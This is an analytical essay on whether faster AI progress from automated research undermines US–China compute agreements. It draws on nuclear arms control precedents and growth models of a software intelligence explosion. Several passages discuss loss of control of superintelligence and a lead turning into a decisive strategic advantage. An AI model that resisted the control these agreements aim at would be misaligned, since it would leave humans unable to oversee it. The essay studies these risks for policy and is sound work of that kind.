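# Does faster AI progress from automated research make agreements to limit computing power unstable?

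## The argument and the terms it uses

A compute agreement is a deal among states, and possibly firms, that limits or monitors how they use computing power to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to control it. These agreements are so far only proposals, and most centre on the United States and China, which do most of the leading AI development.

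The proposals face a strategic objection. AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, which could speed up progress so much that a country a few months ahead would permanently dominate all others. A country that secretly broke a compute agreement might gain that dominance, and those that complied might lose their independence. On this view, the temptation to cheat would be far greater than under the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, and no agreement could last.

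### Compute, automated research and takeoff

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Writers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and stocks of chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its rated speed in 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16 years to perform 10^24 operations and a thousand would need about six days, but real chips run well below their rated speed.

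The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three uses of a developer's compute: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The same chips can do all three, so an agreement requires monitoring what chips are doing as well as who owns them.

Proposed agreements usually limit compute because inspectors can count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few companies design such chips, only a few factories make them, and most of the chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide. Ideas spread more easily than chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that someone could pass on the algorithmic recipe for a leading model in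 a one-hour call.

A limit on compute alone becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend held for three years, a training run just under a fixed cap could reach a capability that had originally required 27 times as many operations.

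Automated AI research is AI research and development done mostly by AI systems. It makes recursive self-improvement possible. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes this as one AI system designing a better one, which then designs an even better one, and so on. The idea was abstract for decades, but Conitzer judges that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible, and notes that AI companies have begun to pursue it.

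Takeoff is the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Superintelligence comes after takeoff. Gan models takeoff using a borrowed scenario in which it lasts 18 months at full speed. That length is an assumption, but the acceleration within it matters to the argument. In Gan's calibration, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

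### The five premises

The objection has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Automated AI research shortens takeoff.
2. During takeoff, a small lead grows.
3. A large enough lead gives its holder lasting dominance.
4. A party that breaks an agreement therefore stands to gain a great deal, and nobody can punish it afterwards.
5. A breach can stay hidden long enough to succeed.

Conclusion: a compute agreement is unstable.

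*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the first three premises under the name "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, human experts now limit the pace of AI research. Once AI systems do the work, the pace depends on how good the best available systems are at research, so the developer with the better systems also improves faster. Any gap then widens at a growing rate. AI systems would also help to relieve shortages of chips or energy, for example by designing more efficient chips and speeding up their production.

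A lead here means the number of months by which one party reached a capability before its rival. Even a lead that stays constant in months can matter more as takeoff goes on. In Gan's scenario, the last three months cover half of all the progress, while three months near the start cover very little. Diffusion is the spread of the leader's methods to rivals through publication, imitation, staff movement or theft. It works against the leader by shortening the catch-up time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

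A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one party dominate all others and keep dominating them. The routes to it that Amadori and colleagues collect include cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms and defences against nuclear missiles. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney gives a sequence of events as one reason to expect such an advantage, though he doesn't endorse every step. In this sequence, one group automates AI research and its small lead grows rapidly. It uses the lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, then builds up economic, industrial and finally military superiority.

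Breakout means breaking an agreement, secretly or openly, to gain such an advantage before others can respond. Success would also remove the usual penalty for cheating, because sanctions and military retaliation only work if the states that impose them can still hurt the offender.

To Aschenbrenner, writing in 2024, an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work.) He thought that if the race was close, any arms control arrangement around the arrival of superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", since "'breakout' is too easy". Each side, he thought, would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that others would act on the same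 incentive. But he did want the United States and its allies to offer China a deal, after they had built a lead of perhaps two years and it was clear who would win.

Some people who do not favour racing share this worry. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson, who is sympathetic to a slowdown, warns that after several years of growth in the world's compute, a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. A government that feared such a project would be tempted to start its own first. Delaney, writing about a stand-off in which the United States and China hold each other back by threatening sabotage, says that without confidence in the other's compliance "each side faces pressure to defect first to gain the upper hand". But he adds that sound verification would make stable cooperation easier to reach.

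The argument also works only if the party that breaks out can control what it builds, an assumption the list leaves out. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect equally fast AI progress but think humanity will lose control of superintelligence. A government that believed this would see little to gain from winning. The game-theoretic paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from losing control as the key variable, and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if that harm is great enough, though it adds that there currently seems to be little room for such a moratorium.

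### Two proposed agreements

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, have drafted a full treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling. Any concentration of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would need about a year to reach the ceiling. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would track down existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Because better algorithms could make up for missing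 chips, the treaty would also ban research that advances general AI or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which makes interviews a practical check. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting an offender's AI projects. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which might last for decades.

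Plan A is a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* (2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The United States and China reach their deal in 2029. Each declares its compute, and both move nearly all their chips into data centres that the other side can audit. New training stops for a time and then resumes under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. Developers publish their research, including architectures and training methods, but keep the finished models closed. From 2035 to 2040 the two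 countries pause AI capability at the level of top human experts and use the systems they have to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo adds a principle of reversibility, under which any compute built since the deal began is destroyed if the deal collapses. The United States would therefore build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could reach the other's.

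The objection affects the two plans differently. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, so a cheater would first have to build that capability under a ban on both large training runs and the relevant research. They warn that once such systems exist, a treaty would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive inspection. Plan A deliberately goes past this point. During its pause, several companies and countries hold expert-level AI and a growing stock of chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's default trajectory, which has only two months between AI that dominates top experts and superintelligence. However, open research under Plan A means no party starts with a large lead, and a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme in breach of the deal, would have little compute. *Additional research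 for Plan A* includes an estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving clear evidence of a violation.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also faces a version of the breakout problem. It leaves existing chips in place, and they acknowledge the concern that a country that broke the treaty might move too quickly for others to stop it. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time a breakout takes to a decade or more. They decided against this to preserve the safe uses of AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the treaty.

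### Three meanings of "unstable"

An agreement is stable if each party prefers to keep it as long as it expects the others to keep it. In Gan's model of two rival countries, cooperation can be stable in this sense while mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two governments that each expect the other to race will race even when a workable deal is available. Critics who call compute agreements unstable may mean any of three failures.

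In the first case, a party stays in the agreement and cheats in secret. This is the case Aschenbrenner and Davidson describe, and the only one that depends on premise 5, that a breach can stay hidden. The natural remedy is better detection.

A party can also withdraw openly. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for finding covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. When withdrawal is open, the argument depends not on secrecy but on the response window, the time in which others can still detect a breakout and act before its gains become irreversible. Open withdrawal also has causes unrelated to AI. Alexander's precedents are New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the JCPOA, the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. Neither ended because a party saw a chance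 to dominate the world. They are evidence that treaties are fragile in general, but they don't particularly support the claim that automated research makes them more so.

Finally, the parties may never sign because they foresee cheating or withdrawal. Gan argues that a deal is workable only if countries would enter it voluntarily, so the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. If both governments are convinced that a few months' lead means permanent dominance, the deal may fail even if they are wrong. But that conviction may affect the two countries differently. Alexander argues that China, as the country behind, would welcome an enforced tie, which leaves the leading country harder to persuade.

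The objection relies much on a contrast with nuclear arms control, so the first question is why countries gained so little by cheating on those agreements. Premise 1, on shorter takeoff, then depends on how much automation speeds up research when chips and experiments remain scarce. Premise 2, on growing leads, depends on how fast rivals can copy the leader. Premise 3, on lasting dominance, depends on whether the leader could overcome nuclear deterrence. Premise 4 combines a claim about how much a country would gain from a breach, after accounting for the risks, with a claim that other states could do nothing about it afterwards. Premise 5 depends on how long a country has to respond to a secret advance and how far a covert project could get on hidden chips. All five premises assume two rivals, and the conclusion may change when a third country has enough compute to matter.

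## Why cheating on nuclear arms agreements brought limited gains

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union both achieved this during the Cold War, largely by putting missiles on submarines that the other side could not find. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, date the change to the early 1960s, when much of the early American advantage disappeared and deterrence began to rest on the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war. From then on, a country gained little by hiding a few warheads, because they did not protect it from retaliation.

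### A hundred hidden warheads

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Suppose two countries sign such a treaty, and the one that complies has a force like the American one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 400 American missiles in underground silos and 14 missile submarines, each with room for 20 missiles and an average of about 90 warheads. If 12 of the submarines are armed at any time, they carry 1,080 warheads. The country also has one warhead on each of its 400 silo missiles, and 60 bombers that count as one warhead each under the treaty's rules. In total, it has 1,540 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers.

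A country that secretly added 100 warheads to its declared 1,550 would gain little from them in a first strike. Aiming two warheads at each of its rival's 400 silos would take 800, and bomber bases and submarine ports might take another 50. The declared force could already hit all of these targets with 700 warheads left over, so the hidden 100 would have no useful targets. If eight of the rival's twelve submarines were at sea, their 720 warheads would survive, as they would have without the cheating. Even if every hidden warhead somehow destroyed a silo missile that would otherwise have escaped, the rival would lose 100 more warheads and still have the 720 at sea.

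The cheater would need to find the other side's submarines, and extra warheads don't help with that. Whether advanced AI could help is a separate dispute. American officials reasoned similarly. In 2010 the State Department told Congress that Russia's potential benefits from cheating on New START appeared "questionable", as The Washington Times (2010) reported. A 2012 Defense Department study found that even a surprise Russian first strike would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to retaliate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ploughshares' *Modernization and Strategic Stability with Russia* (2012) quotes the same study's conclusion that Russia could not gain "a militarily significant advantage by any plausible expansion" of its strategic forces, even by cheating.

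A hundred warheads is also a small number compared with what the treaty allowed. New START did not limit warheads in storage, and Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A country that wanted more deployed warheads could leave the treaty and load stored ones openly.

Russia later tested this tolerance. It stopped admitting inspectors in 2022 and sharing data in 2023. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials could not certify that Russia had stayed under the limit of 1,550 warheads in 2024 and thought it might have gone slightly over. They had high confidence that it had not exceeded the limit on a large scale, and they saw no threat to American security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, cites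 a later State Department disclosure that Russia had probably exceeded the limits more than once, and warns that the true number of deployed warheads could be much higher than most estimates. A large excess would be more worrying, but it would still leave the submarines at sea.

The gains from cheating are limited only if the treaty sets a high ceiling. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero. A few hidden weapons change the balance far more when no other country has any than when others already have many. An agreement banning all countries from building superintelligence is closer to a limit of zero than to New START, so small violations may not be as tolerable.

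### Detect, judge, respond

American governments turned the idea of a tolerable violation into a standard for judging treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring such violations would do political harm. Its standard of "effective verification" therefore covered lesser violations too, although in practice officials applied the two standards in much the same way.

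Countries monitor compliance mostly through satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. From the late 1980s, treaties added detailed data exchanges and inspections in each other's territory. Judging whether the other side has cheated is political as well as technical, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and leaders have to decide how much risk they can accept. They can respond to a suspected violation by complaining, building up their own forces or leaving the treaty.

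Critics of arms control have long thought its weakest part was the response to violations. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to detect Soviet violations and do nothing, because it lacked either the military means or the political will to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes the same complaint, that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, add the case of Germany after the First World War. The other signatories of the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was breaking the treaty's limits on arms but lacked the will to stop it, so better detection would not have helped.

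The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same three-part standard to a country that had no nuclear weapons, where even one bomb would matter. Its American negotiators expressed the standard as a "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. That time depends on how many centrifuges are enriching uranium, how good they are, and how much partly enriched uranium they start with. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials estimated its breakout time at two to three months. The deal cut the number of installed centrifuges to about 6,000, let only 5,060 of them enrich uranium, and capped the stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. The officials estimated that these limits raised the breakout time to about a year. Within that year, inspectors would have to notice the violation, and governments would have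 to agree on what was happening and stop it through sanctions or force.

The estimate covered only the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, so the deal also had them monitor uranium mills and centrifuge production to make a secret plant harder to supply. The deal gave no protection against open withdrawal. The United States left in 2018, while inspectors were still finding that Iran complied.

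A compute agreement could use a similar calculation, with chips in place of centrifuges. But physics fixes the amount of enrichment a bomb needs, whereas the computing an AI system needs falls as methods improve. Suppose training a forbidden system would take twelve months on the chips a country could secretly divert. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, training an equally capable system would take four months after one year and about six weeks after two. Without a ban on algorithmic research, like the one in their draft treaty, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit on chips to preserve the same breakout time.

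### When nuclear weapons did tempt states to strike or cheat

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so no other country could retaliate in kind. Some people argued for using that advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were coldly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. This kind of thinking fits the objection to compute agreements, which predicts that a leader whose new weapon has no counter will be tempted to strike before its rival catches up.

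The government did not act on these ideas, and the monopoly did not become lasting dominance. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly did not deter Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948. Soviet scientists, helped by spies inside the American project, tested a bomb in August 1949, years before 1953, the date American intelligence had thought most likely. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, the United States then focused on preserving its lead by building a larger stockpile, but much of that lead was gone by the early 1960s.

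So a four-year lead in a revolutionary weapon did not give the United States control, even though its rival could not retaliate with the same weapon. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, because an atomic bomb does not help its owner design the next one, while proponents of the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to help design their successors. The United States also never fully tried to turn its monopoly into control, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

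The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 lasted longer than many later agreements. It limited the battleships and other large warships of the main naval powers and provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it needed none because these ships took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and journalists could see them. The British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage might go unnoticed but expected to learn of any large one. Several navies did build cruisers above the agreed weight. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Its rivals therefore had warning, and new battleships would take years more to finish.

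Other states had no such warning about biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, a complete ban that came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. It then secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, the government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. This is perhaps the most worrying precedent for a compute agreement, because a large state hid a banned programme in ordinary-looking laboratories for well over a decade. Yet the programme did not make the Soviet Union dominant, because its adversaries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

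States have also abandoned treaties openly. War on the Rocks lists the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, after Russian violations of the INF Treaty. At a U.S. Senate hearing before the INF withdrawal, one speaker counted significant problems with Russian compliance in three of four agreements. *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026) reported that when New START expired in February 2026, Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Secure retaliation may help explain both the withdrawals and the lack of immediate disaster, since a country that can always retaliate risks little by leaving a treaty, just as it gains little by cheating on one.

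### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control is rare despite the money it could save. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. If the first state stays within a deal, the two of them share the savings from not arming or fighting. If it cheats, it may succeed before the other side finds out. When arming costs nothing, their condition for a deal without inspections simplifies to:

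[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is how much better off the two states are, in total, with the deal than after it breaks down. G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being caught and punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

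Suppose, for illustration, that a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period and G is three times S. The deal then holds only if the chance of detection in each period is at least 22%. The required chance of detection rises to 56% if the gain doubles, or to 50% if the chance of success doubles instead. Automated AI research might both increase the gain and bring success sooner, so a compute agreement might need much better monitoring than a nuclear one.

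States can often improve monitoring by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some level of inspection will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response would be. With near-perfect monitoring, the compliant state would see the other side begin to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would be no worse off. A large temptation to cheat therefore does not by itself make an agreement unstable. However, a compute agreement might slow the response. A country that had closed its own AI projects would need time to restart them, and would be further behind than if it had never signed.

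Real inspections also reveal other secrets, so enough transparency to prove compliance may show a rival where to attack. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off has prevented most deals. Iraq in the 1990s no longer had banned weapons, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

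Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the INF Treaty talks, the United States first demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. The final treaty placed permanent monitors at one production site in each country, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of others. Fujimoto and Benz describe equipment that distinguished two outwardly identical Soviet missiles, one banned and one allowed, by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

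Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three historical settings, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose settings that differ in period, weapons and type of state to see how widely the theory applies. They conclude that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of failures to control arms. In a later book, Vaynman emphasises domestic politics, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement.

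### Inspecting AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the trade-off to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, along with other technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, they would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it, which might expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states will prefer to compete. Instead of limits on AI itself, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by requiring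 separate hardware or digital watermarks.

Their proposal depends on the points that the objection denies. In a footnote, they say such a scheme can work only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long and if the advantage from cheating is limited. They expect rival powers to reach major advances at about the same time, and other governments and companies to see those advances coming. They accept that if a small, secret lead could grow into dominance, the incentive to cheat might be too strong for any agreement.

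A compute agreement avoids part of the inspection problem, because inspectors can count chips without sorting military models from civilian ones. The difficulty returns when they need to know what the chips are doing. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that no comparable method yet exists for detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI system before it happens. But a compute agreement would need only a tool that can show, for example, that a data centre is serving customers and not training a new model, without exposing the model itself. The missile sensor played a similar role in the INF Treaty.

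Dodge and Hochberg, whose paper the National Institute for Public Policy published in July 2026, reject arms control altogether as a model for AI. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same AI system can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. In their view, computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are unsuited to caps or inspection. They also expect any agreement to bind the United States more than China, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese government would help its companies evade it. They recommend that the United States develop AI as fast as possible and, with its allies, deny China the chips, manufacturing tools and expertise it needs.

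Dodge and Hochberg say that computing cannot be capped, which is hard to reconcile with their own policy of having the United States track and restrict the hardware that supplies it. If governments can follow chips well enough to keep them out of China, the same records would help verify an agreement. The smuggling cases they describe, such as a scheme that allegedly misled the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where their servers were going, are evidence that tracking is poor at present, which weakens both policies. Their better point is that inspections inside China would need Beijing's cooperation, while export controls do not. Their historical case is weaker because they cite a poor Soviet record of compliance but name no violation that upset the nuclear balance.

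The table compares the two kinds of agreement and marks where the claims about AI remain in dispute.

| | Nuclear agreements | Compute agreements | Is the AI entry disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small between countries with secure second strikes; much larger for a country trying to get its first bomb | Possibly lasting dominance, if a lead grows and the leader can control its AI | Yes, both how far a lead would grow and what it would bring |
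| Visibility | High for silos, warships and known enrichment plants; low for stored warheads and biological laboratories | High for large data centres; low for small sites, research ideas and what chips are doing | Partly. Most agree that large data centres are visible, but not that inspectors could check their use without exposing secrets |
| Speed of breakout | About a year for one bomb's uranium under the Iran deal; several years for a battleship | Possibly weeks once AI does most AI research; longer if the cheater has few chips | Yes |
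| Ability to retaliate | Survives a breach, because submarines at sea survive a first strike | Nuclear forces remain at first, but the victim may be unable to catch up in AI | Yes, chiefly whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence |

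## How automated AI research could shorten takeoff

For a breakout to take only weeks, AI systems would have to improve AI much faster than people do now. In a country cheating on a compute agreement, they would also have to do so without many more chips. Whether this is possible depends on a feedback loop in which AI software does more of the research as it improves, and that research improves it further.

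### From better software to more researchers

Building a leading model takes engineering, such as writing the code and keeping the training run going, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose AI systems do both. They write the code for a new training method, test it and keep it if it helps. Some of the methods they find let the developer train an equally capable model with less compute, or run the same model on fewer chips. The developer can use the freed compute to train a more capable model or run more copies of the existing one. Either way, it gets more research labour from the same chips and can use it to look for further improvements.

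Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argue that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating without extra chips or people.

There are also economic loops, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models these loops but leaves them out of its empirical analysis, partly because they would be slower. A compute agreement would directly restrict chip purchases, but the software loop could continue after the number of chips stopped growing.

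Two things weaken the loop. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of discovery. Ideas also get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain developers can make only once.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this contest with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth from research in general. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets out of each chip, and let R be research labour. Then:

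growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower values reflect duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do the research, growth slows as A rises unless the developer keeps hiring.

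If AI systems do the research, R rises with A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Most writers express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Researchers can try to measure r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough new labour for the next doubling.

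If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the second takes 87, the third 76 and the tenth 29. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 579 days instead of the 1,000 they would take at a steady pace. The equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 770 days, so it must stop applying as software approaches its physical limits. If β is 0.7 instead, r falls to 0.86, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and ten of them take almost 1,400 days.

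Takeoff could be short even with r below 1, because automation also causes a one-off jump in the amount of research labour. Suppose that AI systems multiply research labour by ten. With λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes about four times as fast. With β = 0.7, it then slows down, but it returns to its old pace only after efficiency has doubled 20 times, a millionfold gain. Much of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating. But the first premise of the objection to compute agreements requires only a shorter takeoff, which a large enough jump could cause.

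### Whether experiments would run short of compute

The equation includes the number of researchers but not the compute they need to test their ideas. AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going mostly to experiments. The main objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion is that a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

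How serious it is depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to that of compute, firms respond by raising their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. A high σ means that one input easily replaces the other, and a σ of zero means that they work only in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace R in the growth equation with a combination of research compute K and research labour L:

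F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Suppose K stays fixed and γ is 0.5. If σ is 2, ten times as much labour gives about four times as much effective research, and a hundred times as much labour gives about 30 times as much. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour gives only 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of labour gives more than twice as much.

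The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β. In the worked example, that requires labour's weight to be more than two thirds. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

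But a bottleneck could rule out an explosion and still allow a large increase in the speed of research. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour doubles the amount of research when the weight of compute is 0.5, and increases it tenfold when the weight is 0.1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their 27 observations come from various years between 2014 and 2024. The companies shifted heavily towards compute, which gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and compute can easily replace each other, so the bottleneck is weak.

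They then tried a second version, because leading models have grown enormously and useful experiments on them may have to grow too. Measured in experiments near the size of a leading model, research compute has not become cheap. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

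The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact share matters little for their method, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

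So the dispute is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a developer can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the size of a leading AI model, it can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. In the second version of the model, human-level skill at extrapolation does not change the outcome, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. To change the outcome, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

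Past progress gives some support to the pessimists. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from innovations that work better at larger scale. The other innovations contributed a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. If that pattern holds, software progress would slow sharply once training compute stopped growing, as it would under a compute agreement. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, and that they would have looked for different methods if the supply of chips had been fixed.

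### Estimates of how strong the loop is

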